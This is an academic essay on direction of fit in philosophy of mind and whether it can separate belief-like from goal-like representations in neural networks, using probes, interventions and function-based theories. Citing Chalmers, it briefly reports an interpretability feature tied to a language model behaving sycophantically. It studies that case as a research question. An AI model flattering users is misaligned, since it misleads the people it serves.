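# Direction of fit as a test for telling belief-like from goal-like representations in neural networks

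## Two ways a representation can fail to match the world

Direction of fit, a term from the philosophy of mind and language, specifies whether a representation or the world should change when the two do not match. If someone believes a shop is open and it turns out to be closed, the belief should change. Someone who intends to open the shop at nine keeps the intention and unlocks the door. The difference matters for artificial neural networks because researchers can read much information from a network's internal states without knowing whether a given state describes the world or sets what the network brings about.

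The standard example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine. When his wife points this out, he would hardly change "butter" to "margarine" on the list, because the mistake lies in what he did in the shop. Now suppose the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine. The mistake is then in the detective's list, and he corrects it by altering the list, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Intention".

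The difference between the shopper's list and the detective's shows only in where the mistake lies when a list and the basket disagree. The two lists could have the same words in the same order, and both will match the basket if the shopper makes no slip and the detective is careful. Someone who found them in the street afterwards could not tell which was which. Anscombe holds that the shopper's list has the same relation to the groceries whether he wrote it himself to express his intention or his wife gave it to him as an order.

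### Content, attitude and direction

The two lists have the same content, meaning the condition a representation is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" as sentences that share the content that the door is shut. A speaker can use them to ask whether the door is shut, order someone to shut it, or assert that it is shut. Philosophers of language call this difference a difference in the force of an utterance. The words alone often don't determine the force. A person who hears "You'll be more punctual in the future" may understand every word and still not know whether it was a prediction, a command or a threat.

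Mental states have a similar structure. Someone who asserts that it is snowing expresses a belief that it is snowing, and someone who promises to read *Middlemarch* expresses an intention to read it. Belief and intention are attitudes, or ways of holding a content. The philosopher John Searle, who did the most to popularise direction of fit, writes an attitude as S(p), where p is the content and S is the way the person holds it, according to the University of Western Ontario course notes *Searle Ch. 2 The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*. The same p, such as "the door is open", can be the content of a belief, desire, intention, hope, fear, or supposition made for the sake of argument, so knowing p is not enough to identify S.

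Direction of fit sorts the attitudes. A belief has the mind-to-world direction: the representation is to change to match the world. Desires and intentions have the world-to-mind direction: the world is to change to match the representation. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, uses the names "thetic" for the direction of belief and "telic" for the direction of desire and intention, a pair of terms that he credits to the philosopher Humberstone. Success differs accordingly. A belief succeeds by being true, a desire by coming to fulfilment, and an intention when its holder carries it out. For everyday cases Searle has a quick check, which is to ask whether it makes sense to call the state true or false. A belief that the door is open can be false. An intention to open the door can fail, but nobody would call it false. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*,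 put the general lesson that philosophers drew from the shopper and the detective in terms of aims: some attitudes aim at representing things as they are, others at getting things done. (Whether "is to change" states a norm or describes what the attitude tends to do is a matter on which the definitions divide.)

The names "mind-to-world" and "world-to-mind" are easy to misread. Frost notes that a reader who thinks about causes will naturally take "mind-to-world" to mean that the mind acts on the world, which would make it a name for desire and intention when it is actually a name for belief. The phrase is short for "the mind is to fit the world", so it specifies which of the two should change to match the other, regardless of which causes the change.

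In Searle's examples, the direction of causation is the opposite of the direction of fit. When someone sees that the cat is on the mat, the cat's being there causes the visual experience, so causation runs from world to mind. The fit is mind-to-world, because the experience is wrong if there is no cat. When someone intends to raise an arm, the intention makes the arm go up, so causation runs from mind to world. The fit is world-to-mind, because the arm's movement has to match the intention.

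### Looking inside a trained network

Suppose a small neural network controls a simulated robot that moves through a building with a door. The network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them according to the strengths of its connections, called weights, and passes on a number, called its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change from moment to moment with the robot's camera input. A person's lasting knowledge that Paris is the capital of France would have its counterpart in the weights, and a judgement the person is making right now would have its counterpart in the activations.

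Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The designers write a rule that awards points, say for reaching the far room. As the robot tries different actions, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more points more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that takes the robot's observations and returns an action or a probability for each available action. Nothing in this procedure marks any activation as a belief or a goal. The reward rule is outside the network. The weights only have to produce actions that score well, and the designers do not choose what role each of the network's internal states plays.

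Researchers use probes to find out what information those states carry. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular piece of information from a network's activations. The researcher records the activations at many moments, labels each moment by whether the door was open, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If it does well on moments left out of training, the activations carry information about the door. In one well-known case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to work out from its activations which squares held black tiles and which held white ones.

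A probe shows which conditions in the world an activation correlates with, but such correlations are easy to find, and the network may never use the information the activation carries. Researchers therefore also intervene, overwriting or shifting an activation while the network runs to see how it affects what the network does. In the Othello network, changing the pattern for a black tile on square e4 into the pattern for a white tile led to moves that suited a white tile there.

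### What the probe leaves open

Suppose a probe for "the door is open" works well on the robot, but at some moment it outputs "open" while the door is shut. The network may wrongly represent the door as open, perhaps because something blocks the camera. In that case, the robot will drive into the door, and the activation should change once the camera has a clear view. Alternatively, the network may represent an open door as a goal. The robot will then go for the handle, and the activation should stay as it is until the door opens. The probe's output is the same in both cases, so a researcher who has only that output can't tell which explanation is right, much like the person who found the lists in the street.

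If the first explanation is right, the activation is a belief-like representation, an internal state with a mind-to-world direction of fit. If the second is right, it is a goal-like representation, with a world-to-mind direction of fit. Neither term implies that the network has beliefs or goals in the full human sense.

Belief-like and goal-like representations are harder to tell apart when the robot is competent. If it nearly always gets the door open soon after it starts trying, a goal-like representation of an open door will often coincide with an open door, and a probe trained on the door's state could pick it up. An intervention that shifts the activation from "shut" to "open" should change the robot's behaviour in either case, because beliefs and goals both shape action. Telling them apart therefore requires a planned test of how the behaviour changes, not just whether it does.

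In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that this gap matters for AI safety. He writes about mechanistic interpretability, which explains what AI systems do in terms of their internal mechanisms. Much of the work in this field finds concepts, such as a pattern of activation that corresponds to cats or to the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers wants researchers to also find propositional attitudes, which are whole propositions together with the way the system holds them.

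He argues that identifying the concepts active in a system is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Decoding the whole content is not enough either. A system may represent that a war has broken out, or it may have the outbreak of a war as its goal. He makes the same point about fairness. A system may represent that lenders often turn down members of some demographic group, which could be correct and even useful information, or it may have turning them down as a goal. In both examples, a researcher who had decoded the content perfectly would still not know whether there was anything to worry about.

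Chalmers expects some readers to object to talk of beliefs and desires in machines, so he uses a looser notion that does not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. As the room warms, the reading rises while the setting stays the same. An engineer who found only the number 70 on a wire inside the device could not tell whether the room was already warm or still cold with the heating on.

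Chalmers proposes a long-term aim he calls thought logging, in which a second system would list an AI system's attitudes as they arise. His example is a short log for a chess program. It lists the goal of winning the game, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. Each entry begins by naming the attitude. Without those labels, a reader could not tell a program that aims to win from one that expects to win.

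In January 2025 Chalmers reviewed the available methods and found that they dealt poorly with attitudes. Probes suit belief-like states but do not obviously extend to goals. To train a probe, a researcher needs correct labels, which are easy to look up for a door or a board position. To label goals, the researcher would need an independent way of knowing the network's goals, which are what the probe is meant to find. Another method, the sparse auto-encoder, re-describes a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It had found millions of candidate concepts in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including a feature that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers remarks that the results did not make clear whether the model had sycophancy as an explicit goal or the feature reflected a habit of behaviour with no such goal behind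 it.

Chalmers argues for knowing a system's attitudes but grants that there was not yet a broad and reliable technique for finding them. Direction of fit is a natural place to look for one, at least for separating beliefs from goals, because it concerns what happens when a representation and the world don't match. In a network, a researcher can create such mismatches at will by changing either the world or the activation. Can we then use which side changes to tell which of a trained network's internal representations describe how things are and which set what the system brings about?

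## How philosophers have defined the two directions

Some philosophers define direction of fit by what a state tends to do when it does not match the world, and others by what ought to happen. The first, descriptive kind of definition seems the better place to start, because an experimenter can observe what an activation in a network tends to do, while it is much less clear how anyone would find out what it ought to do. Frost calls Michael Smith's definition, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), the most widely cited and criticised of the descriptive ones.

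### Smith's three dispositions

Smith needed a definition of the two directions for a dispute about motivation. Followers of David Hume hold that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. On this view, someone who learns that the building is on fire heads for the exit only because they also have a desire, such as the desire to stay alive. Smith defends this view by arguing that beliefs have one direction of fit, desires have the other, and no state can have both. Law (2007) points out in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith kept words like "ought" out of the definition because he later wanted to use it to explain what judgements about "ought" are, and the explanation would otherwise have been circular.

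The definition concerns what happens to a state with the content p when its holder has a perception with the content that not-p. Frost finds three separate dispositions in it:

- (a) the disposition to lapse, or go out of existence, on a perception that not-p;
- (b) the disposition to persist through a perception that not-p;
- (c) the disposition to move the agent to bring it about that p.

A belief that p tends to end when the person perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to persist and to move the person to make p true. Suppose someone believes that there is milk in the fridge, opens the door and sees none. They stop believing it. If they also wanted there to be milk in the fridge, they still want it, and they go to the shop to buy some.

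Because these are dispositions, a state can have them without showing them. A true belief that nothing ever seems to contradict still has (a), since it would disappear if the believer had a contrary perception. Smith is describing a functional role, meaning what brings a state about, what removes it and what it causes. He doesn't mention neurons, consciousness or language, so his description is fairly easy to apply to a machine.

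Smith writes that a belief "tends to" lapse when it meets a contrary perception. Law argues that this must mean every belief has the disposition to lapse, even if circumstances sometimes stop it from showing. If it meant only that most beliefs lapse most of the time, some beliefs would lack the feature, and the definition wouldn't explain what makes them beliefs. Sugar, for example, is soluble even though a lump of it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated with sugar. A counterexample would therefore have to be a belief that lacks the disposition altogether, not just one that survives a single contrary perception.

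### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) describes several apparent counterexamples to Smith's account. Fred is sure it will not rain, and he stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole believes in God and goes on believing, though she grants that the existence of evil makes it appear that there is no God. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance makes him less certain. If every belief has (a), we would apparently have to say that Fred and Nicole only wish they were right, and that Jim does not believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

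The case of Sue is a problem for the definition of desire. Sue says she roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but she often switches teams depending on the results. Her desire that the 49ers do well lapses when she sees them doing badly, although a desire is supposed to persist. One could reply that Sue really wants to be rooting for whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp answer that she can satisfy that wish only by wanting some particular team to win, and that this second desire is the one that lapses.

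Smith suggests handling awkward desires by looking at betting as well, because someone who desires that p should be willing to buy tickets in a lottery with p as the prize. This does not help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a lottery that awarded them the win would not give her that.

Frost gives simpler cases. Someone who wants a certain car to be red now, and sees that it is blue, gives up the desire. (They may start wanting it to be red soon, but that is a different desire.) Someone who has trusted a friend for years may respond to evidence of the friend's guilt by looking for reasons to doubt it. Law adds adaptive preferences, which are desires that shrink to fit what people can get. Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their health higher than men rated theirs, although they were no healthier. He suggested that the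 women had become content with poor health because they knew health care was harder for them to get. Law takes this to mean that their desire for better care lapsed once they saw that it would go unfulfilled.

Some of these cases are stronger than others. Fred's belief may still have the disposition even though his stubbornness blocks it, just as sugar in saturated water is still soluble even though it can't dissolve. Nicole's contrary "perception" is really an argument, and Smith's definition may not cover arguments. Jim's belief is harder to explain away, because it is unclear what a perception that 2 + 2 is not 4 would be, and it is strange to say that a belief is disposed to respond to something that cannot occur.

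A defender of Smith could also weaken (a). In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton argues that believing something requires only the ability to revise it in response to relevant evidence against it, not a strong inclination to do so. She reasons that people are rationally obliged to revise their beliefs when they get such evidence, so they must be able to. On this view, Fred and Nicole have beliefs as long as they could change their minds, however unlikely they are to do so.

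In Law's own counterexample, a teacher uses a metre-stick to draw two parallel lines of equal length on the board and checks that they look equal. He then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer than the other. He still believes that the lines are equal, without stubbornness or strain. Law sees no reason to say that the belief is disposed to lapse and that something is holding it in place.

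The natural reply is that the teacher does not trust the appearance, because he has just measured the lines, so perhaps (a) should cover only perceptions that the person takes to be accurate. But taking a perception to be accurate looks very much like having a belief about it. Sobel and Copp make their main argument at this point.

### The circularity dilemma

Their argument goes as follows.

1. Smith wants to explain what beliefs and desires are, so his definition may not rely on the notion of either.
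2. The bare fact that not-p does not dislodge a belief that p. If a flatmate finishes the milk while its owner is out, the owner's belief stays as it was. Some state has to bring the fact into the mind, and Sobel and Copp call it the introduced state.
3. The introduced state either amounts to a belief that not-p or it does not.
4. If it does, the definition explains belief by what beliefs do to each other, and so relies on the notion it should explain.
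5. If it does not, a person can have the introduced state and dismiss it, and then it has no tendency to dislodge the belief that p.
6. So no introduced state makes the definition both informative and correct.

Smith seems to have seen the danger in step 4, which is that "perceiving that not-p" already involves a belief. We would not say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believed it was. Smith instead refers to a perception "with the content that" not-p, which a person can have while thinking it an illusion. But this wording leads to step 5. On a hot day a dry road often seems to have puddles on it, and an experienced driver who sees them has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

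One could reject step 1. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone did not read Smith as offering an analysis of belief, and if Smith wasn't offering one, circularity is not a flaw in his account. Sobel and Copp think Smith was offering one, because he presents his account as an answer to what a desire is.

They also consider whether another introduced state would escape the dilemma, such as a perception that counts as evidence that not-p. But the person would have to judge that the perception is evidence, and that judgment is a belief.

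A cleverer proposal requires only that the introduced state have the content not-p, without specifying what kind of state it is. Suppose beliefs and desires were the only states. A new belief that not-p tends to dislodge a belief that p, but a new desire that not-p does not, since wanting the fridge to be empty is no reason to think it is. A desire that p survives a belief that not-p, and arguably also a desire that not-p, because people often have conflicting desires. Beliefs would then be the only states that tend to be dislodged by some state with the opposite content, so we could identify them without first saying what kind of state dislodges them.

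The proposal would wrongly count some intentions and desires as beliefs, because other states can dislodge them. A new desire not to visit Paris has some tendency to dislodge an earlier intention to visit, and settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to dislodge the desire to see it.

The dilemma is a serious problem for any definition of belief based on one reaction to one kind of input. As Sobel and Copp acknowledge, it is less of a problem for the broader view that beliefs and desires are states with different functional roles. They think a plausible version of that view would give each kind of state various roles, including roles in inference, and would not rely on direction of fit alone to separate them.

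### From two dispositions to many packages

Smith has a similar fallback. Frost reports that in an endnote, Smith recommends that philosophers stop talking about direction of fit and speak directly about patterns of dispositions. He finds the phrase too loose for many of the purposes philosophers use it for. When he does use it, readers should take him to mean the full sets of dispositions that make up believing and desiring.

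Frost thinks that this concedes more than Smith admits. A state cannot both lapse and persist on the same perception, so (a) and (b) exclude each other. But (c) concerns what the agent does, and Smith does not show that it can occur only with (b). His definition therefore leaves room for a state that lapses when its holder perceives that not-p but, while it lasts, moves its holder to bring about p. Frost argues that such a state could last long enough to move someone, since even an ordinary belief can survive a contrary appearance for a while if its holder has grounds to doubt the appearance. And once packages can contain any dispositions we like, there is no reason to expect exactly two packages.

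The opposite combination, persistence without any push to act, certainly exists. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, gives the example of a stick half under water, which still looks bent to someone who runs a hand along it and feels that it is straight. This visual experience has (b) without (c), because it persists but does not move anyone to bend the stick, so it belongs to neither of Smith's kinds. Archer concludes that by Smith's definition the experience has the direction of fit of a desire, but Smith also requires (c). Imagining and pretending, which Archer also mentions, can have (b) without (c) too.

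So there are at least four combinations. Beliefs lapse in the face of contrary evidence and do not by themselves move anyone to act. Desires persist and move their holders to act, while illusions and daydreams persist without doing so. A fourth kind of state would lapse and also move its holder to act, but a definition cannot settle whether any such states exist.

David Velleman offers a different descriptive contrast, which he calls direction of guidance. What a belief represents causes the belief, while a choice causes what it represents. This is close to the direction of causation that Searle distinguishes from direction of fit, and Frost shows why it is a poor substitute for direction of fit. The belief "I am a failure" can help make its holder a failure, and the belief that a relationship isn't working can help end it, yet neither is a choice or a desire. Nor does tomorrow's rain cause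 today's belief that it will rain, unless effects can come before their causes. Velleman has a more careful version, in which mental mechanisms that track the truth regulate beliefs. This accounts for the rain example, but it contrasts a state's relation to a regulating mechanism with a state's relation to its object, and these are not opposite directions of a single relation.

Velleman's difficulty with self-fulfilling beliefs also shows that (c) needs care. A belief can help make itself true without its holder doing anything in order to make it true. Smith writes that the state disposes its subject to bring p about, which suggests a narrower condition than contributing to p's truth, since the subject's action must be guided by p.

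### Definitions in terms of what ought to change

Several of the counterexamples to Smith involve faulty beliefs, such as Fred's unreasonable belief or one that someone keeps against all the evidence. One might therefore say that a belief is a state that ought to lapse when the evidence is against it, whether or not it does.

Searle describes direction of fit in terms of responsibility for fitting. If a belief is false, the belief is at fault, but when an intention fails, the fault lies "so to speak" with the world. He treats direction of fit as primitive, without analyzing it. Mark Platts, who had doubts about the distinction, writes in *Ways of Meaning* (1979) that one should discard a false belief, whereas an unfulfilled desire is not yet a reason to discard the desire, and "crudely" it is the world that should change. Frost thinks the word "crudely" hides a real difficulty. If someone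 wants to commit murder out of curiosity, there is no obvious sense in which the world should change to fit the desire.

Humberstone, in a paper of 1992, tried to say where the "should" comes from. His answer is that people have intentions about their own attitudes, and that these second-order intentions are part of what makes a state a belief or a desire. He writes them like this:

Mind-to-world: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

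World-to-mind: Intend(p / Wp)

Here B stands for believing, W for wanting (or having some other favourable attitude), ¬ for "not", and the stroke for "given that". The first line describes someone who intends not to believe p, given that p is false. The second describes someone who intends that p be the case, given that they want p. The condition after the stroke is fixed, and whatever comes before the stroke has to fit it. So the belief has to change to fit the world in the first line, while the world has to change to fit the want in the second.

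Frost raises two objections, both of which Humberstone acknowledges. The first is that people do not always intend to satisfy their desires. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette without intending to have one, and under the second line of Humberstone's definition her craving would not have the direction of a desire. Humberstone accepts that "intend" is too strong but does not offer a replacement. The second objection is that the definition is circular, because an intention itself has the world-to-mind direction and so one of the two directions is used to explain both. The definition is also hard to apply to neural networks. A network would need intentions about its own internal states before any of those states could be belief-like, which is a demanding condition for the small network that steers a robot through a door.

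Nick Zangwill (1998) defines the two directions by how mental states rationally support one another. A state with the content p is a belief only if the perceptual experience that p would make that state rational, and a desire only if the state by itself would make it rational to intend to bring about p. Sobel and Copp reply that this definition has the same problem as Smith's, because an experience does not make a belief rational if the person dismisses it as an illusion, and it already involves a belief if the person trusts it.

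They also object to normative definitions in general. If we define beliefs as states that ought to be true and desires as states that are merely satisfied or unsatisfied, we still have to explain why beliefs can be true and desires can't, which was the original question. They also think such definitions get the order of explanation wrong. Murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killings that count as murder. Likewise, they argue, beliefs ought to track the world because of some non-normative fact about beliefs, such as the fact that they can track it. The norm would then follow from what beliefs are, so it could not be what makes them beliefs. A defender of normative definitions would have to explain what is special about beliefs that lets the norm come before the non-normative facts.

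The objection would stand even if Zangwill found a suitable introduced state. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, nevertheless defends a normative definition, partly against Sobel and Copp. On this view, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. The definition is asymmetric because it treats only desires as sources of reasons. Frost objects that definitions based on reasons seem to imply that a desire to murder gives its holder a reason to murder. Frost also objects that they presuppose we can already tell reasons for belief from reasons for action, in which case we have little need of direction of fit.

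### Whether one state can have both directions

Philosophers call a single state with both directions of fit a "besire". Moral judgements are the usual proposed examples. Someone who judges that she ought to keep a promise can be mistaken, as with a belief, but the judgement also seems to motivate her without a separate desire. Smith holds that no state could have both directions, because it would have to both lapse and persist in response to the same perception. This argument rules out a state with (a) and (b), but not one with (a) and (c).

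Much of the disagreement disappears if the two directions can have different contents. Huw Price argued in 1989 that even if a belief that p cannot be a desire that p, it might still be a desire that q. The judgement about the promise could have the mind-to-world direction towards "I ought to keep it" and the world-to-mind direction towards "I keep it". According to Laitinen, in *Against representations with two directions of fit*, there is now a widespread consensus that besires are possible only if each direction has a different content.

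Searle, however, claims that a single content can have both directions. When a group accepts that squirrel pelt is money, the acceptance represents squirrel pelt as money and thereby makes it money. Laitinen objects with a version of the shopping list. Suppose the list includes bananas but the basket has none. A shopper should add bananas to the basket, and a detective should cross them off the list. If the list had both directions, both changes should happen, leaving bananas in the basket but not on the list. The two would still not match, so both should change again, and so on forever. On the dispositional reading, the tendency to change and the tendency to endure would cancel out. Laitinen accepts that collective acceptance may create money, but distinguishes causing something from having a direction of fit.

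The argument works if having both directions means that the state and the world must both change at once. It does not rule out a state that moves its holder to act but lapses if the holder takes in the contrary evidence. Such a state has dispositions (a) and (c), which need never operate at the same time.

Law defends besires with a single content in another way. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you succeed. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief, and self-interest gives you a reason to keep it. These reasons don't contradict each other because they involve different kinds of "ought", and Law thinks that beliefs and desires are likewise subject to different kinds of norm. The example shows that one state can be subject to both a norm that favors keeping it and a norm that favors dropping it. But a reason to keep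 the belief is not a reason to get pixies onto the wall, so the example doesn't show a state with the full world-to-mind direction.

### Frost's case against a single relation

If beliefs and desires answer to different kinds of norm, it is unclear why we should call them two directions of one thing. Frost argues that we should not, having looked for a single norm that covers both and found none. The metaphor suggests that there is one relation, "ought to fit", between mind and world. In belief the mind ought to fit the world, and in desire the world ought to fit the mind. Such a relation would explain why there are exactly two directions, since two terms can be ordered in only two ways.

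The norm that defines direction of fit can't be moral, because some desires are wicked. It can't be usefulness or survival either, because a false belief can be useful and even help its holder survive. Norms of rationality raise the same problem as reasons, since we would first have to distinguish rational belief from rational action. The best remaining candidate is a bare standard of correctness, on which a belief is correct if it matches its object, and the object of a desire or intention is correct if it matches that desire or intention.

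Every belief is either correct or not, but even this standard does not apply to every intention. In Anscombe's example, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so no purchase could be at fault for failing to match his intention.

Intentions and beliefs also differ in content. A person intends to do something, such as buy butter, but believes that something is so. A theorist can remove this difference by letting desires and intentions have any content at all, even that 2 + 2 = 4, but they then lose the special connection with action that was the reason for distinguishing them from beliefs.

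Frost argues that it is a mistake to hold the world responsible for a mismatch. Someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans may complain that they ought to fit, but this is petulant, because jeans cannot respond to a demand. Only the person can, by changing a belief or by acting. Frost takes Anscombe's real contrast to be between a mistake in judgement and a mistake in performance, and therefore between a kind of state and a kind of event.

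This is a strong argument against the symmetry of the two directions. Belief and desire still differ, and Frost wants philosophers to study those differences directly.

### Direction and revision

All the definitions so far tie the mind-to-world direction to revision. Archer argues in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* that this is a mistake. Someone who assumes that p for the sake of argument, or fantasises that p, represents things as being a certain way. These states seem to have the same direction of fit as belief, yet nobody has to give up a fantasy because it is false. Archer concludes that a state's direction of fit is distinct from its conditions of revision. Beliefs, unlike fantasies, aim at truth, which is why they are subject to revision when false.

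He proposes to identify a state's direction of fit by the inferences it can enter into. The statements "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away" together imply that Professor Smith is away. If the order "Shut the office door!" replaces the first statement, nothing follows about Professor Smith, because the order is consistent with the door being open. Beliefs behave like the first statement and desires like the order, but fantasies also behave like the first statement. A man pretending to be Harry Potter can reason that if he is Harry Potter, then Voldemort killed his parents, and conclude within the pretence that Voldemort killed them.

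Archer allows that orders may have a logic of their own. For example, "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce!" seem to yield "Fight for freedom!" But this inference is not valid in the classical sense, because classical validity means that the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, and orders are neither true nor false.

Sobel and Copp's objection exposes a weakness in his proposal. He defines the belief side as the states whose content, together with the way their holder has it, can be true, but part of the original question was why some states can be true. The inferences are still useful as evidence. We can use them to recognise a supposition, which (a) would miss because a supposition need not lapse when the facts are against it.

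### What carries over to a network

Someone studying a network can use Smith's dispositions without accepting them as a definition of belief, because each one concerns what would happen under a change that an experimenter can make. With the robot whose activation represents the door as open, an experimenter can test for (a) or (b) by showing the camera a shut door and recording whether the activation disappears or persists. To test for (c), the experimenter sets the activation and observes whether the robot works to get the door open.

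Sobel and Copp's dilemma is less troublesome here, because one can describe the camera's input as an array of pixels without mentioning beliefs. But a network may still discount a camera image, much as the driver discounts the puddles, and the activation would then persist even if it were belief-like. The experimenter could check whether other parts of the network registered the shut door, but only by relying on another state already assumed to be belief-like. That assumption would make a definition of belief circular, but in an experiment it is a source of error, which one can reduce by starting with inputs that the network has every opportunity to use.

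Persistence alone is also weak evidence of a goal, because the activation might be a supposition or might be stuck. For (c), the robot's actions have to be of a kind that would get the door open, and they should adjust when the first attempt fails.

The normative definitions are harder to apply, because a network's activations and weights don't show what a state ought to do. The norm would have to come from somewhere else, possibly from the network's training.

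Frost's argument is a reason not to look for a single measurement that separates beliefs from goals. Lapsing is a response to evidence, while moving the agent is an effect on action, so they need separate tests, and a state's result on one does not determine its result on the other. In people, the states that lapse may usually be different from the states that move the agent. But training rewards a network for its actions, and nothing in that procedure requires the same division. A prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts, for instance, might guide the network's actions until the evidence goes against it, and then lapse.

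## Function and training as the source of the distinction

Something has gone wrong when a heart stops pumping but not when a glacier stops moving, although both obey the same physical laws and neither has reasons or intentions. Many philosophers of biology explain this difference by the heart's history. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, and a heart that doesn't pump is failing to perform it. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that learning can set standards in a similar way. Training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others, so a trained network also has features that exist because of what they did earlier.

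A standard of this kind could supply the "ought" that a network's activations and weights do not show by themselves. It also avoids Frost's difficulty with wicked desires. A state whose function is to bring about a murder fails if the victim survives, but it doesn't follow that the murder morally ought to happen or that anyone has a reason to commit it.

Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions a leaking hose that nobody manages to repair because its fumes overcome everyone who comes near. Poisoning people keeps the leak going, but it is not the leak's function. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, therefore accepts only certain histories as sources of function: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's own persistence.

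What a state is for also depends on what uses it. Ruth Millikan explains content by the functions of two mechanisms, a producer that makes the representation and a consumer that acts on it. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees watch the dance and fly to the nectar. A representation has directive content if its function is to make the consumer bring something about, such as a flight to a certain place. It has descriptive content if the producer's function is to make it when some condition holds, such as nectar being in that place, because the consumer's response succeeds only then. Millikan calls states like the dance, which describe and direct at once, pushmi-pullyu representations. In a neural network, the later layers that take in an activation are its consumers.

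### What a state contributes to success

Shea keeps the idea of function but drops the requirement of a single producer and a single consumer, because brains have many interacting parts. His theory covers states simpler than human beliefs and desires, such as those that guide a reaching arm or track a rat's position. These states are also closer to what we are likely to find in a small network.

He begins with what the whole system achieves. An outcome is one of its task functions if the system produces it robustly, in response to various inputs and in various conditions, and if one of the accepted histories has stabilised it. For a trained robot, reaching the far room could be a task function. Shea then looks for an internal state R whose correlation with some condition C helps to explain how the system performs its task functions. The explanation must be "unmediated", meaning that the correlation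 with C does the explaining itself and C is not just a stand-in for something else that R correlates with. When R meets this requirement, he defines its content as follows:

- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of the explanation.
- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when R is active is part of the explanation, and this part does not depend on R's producing C.

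Activating a directive state would be pointless if C were already the case, whereas a descriptive state is useful only because C is the case or soon will be. The second definition includes its qualification because a state that successfully makes an animal get sugar also correlates with the animal's getting sugar. Without the qualification, every successful directive state would also count as descriptive.

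Shea accepts that inputs often cause descriptive states and that directive states often cause outputs, but he doesn't use this simpler account as the definition. One of his case studies, the command that raises an arm, shows why.

When a person holds the right arm out to the side, the brain sends a motor command that makes the arm go up. The command explains the movement by producing it, so it has the directive content "raise the right arm". But the weight of an outstretched arm would tip the body to one side, so other motor systems respond to the same command by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis, before sensory feedback could show that the arm has moved. This adjustment keeps the person upright only if the arm does go up. Otherwise it would push the body off balance the other way. The arm's being up therefore helps explain how the person stays upright.

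Shea argues that the command also has the descriptive content that the arm is, or will shortly be, raised. In his view, the qualification does not rule this out, even though the command causes the arm to go up. The balancing muscles would do their job just as well if the command had no effect on the arm and were merely triggered by some other sign that the arm was about to rise.

A single state can therefore have both directions of fit towards the same condition, which most philosophers who discuss besires think impossible. Laitinen objected that a list with both directions would need endless correction. The command to raise the arm avoids this problem because the arm muscles use it as an instruction, while the leg muscles use it as information. If someone holds the arm down, the command is unsatisfied as an instruction and false as information. Shea's definitions explain both failures without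 saying whether the state or the world should change. They define what makes a state succeed, and getting from there to direction of fit, understood as what should change, takes a further step.

Marc Artiga objects that Millikan's version would make all representations directive. A descriptive representation is useful only if it leads to some range of behaviours, so it seems to have the function of producing one or another of them. The objection matters for networks because training rewards only actions, so every useful activation has to affect them somehow. Shea replies that "do this, or that, or that" poorly explains why any particular outcome is robust or why training or evolution stabilised it. The better explanation is usually that the state tracked something in the world and other parts of the system used this information to select an action.

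The same state can also change roles. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are active when the rat is at particular locations. Shea supposes, for illustration, that once the rat has worked out a route, the cell for the next location, y, becomes active as a target, and the rat moves to reduce the difference between the target and its current position. The cell's activity would then mean "move to y", although the same activity means "I am at y" when the rat's senses cause it. If a network worked like this, a researcher could not permanently label a unit as belief-like, because the right label would depend on what other parts of the network were doing with the unit's activity at the time.

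### When a cause of behaviour is a representation

A state can shape what a system does without representing anything. The heart's contractions make the blood distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to say they tell it to. Ward (2026) calls such states triggers in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Her other main example is the spinal motoneuron, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract when it fires. The title refers to the philosopher William Ramsey's challenge to explain what job a state must do in a system to count as a representation. Ward points out that the usual answers, such as that the state tracks something in the environment, were made for descriptive states and do not clearly apply to directive ones.

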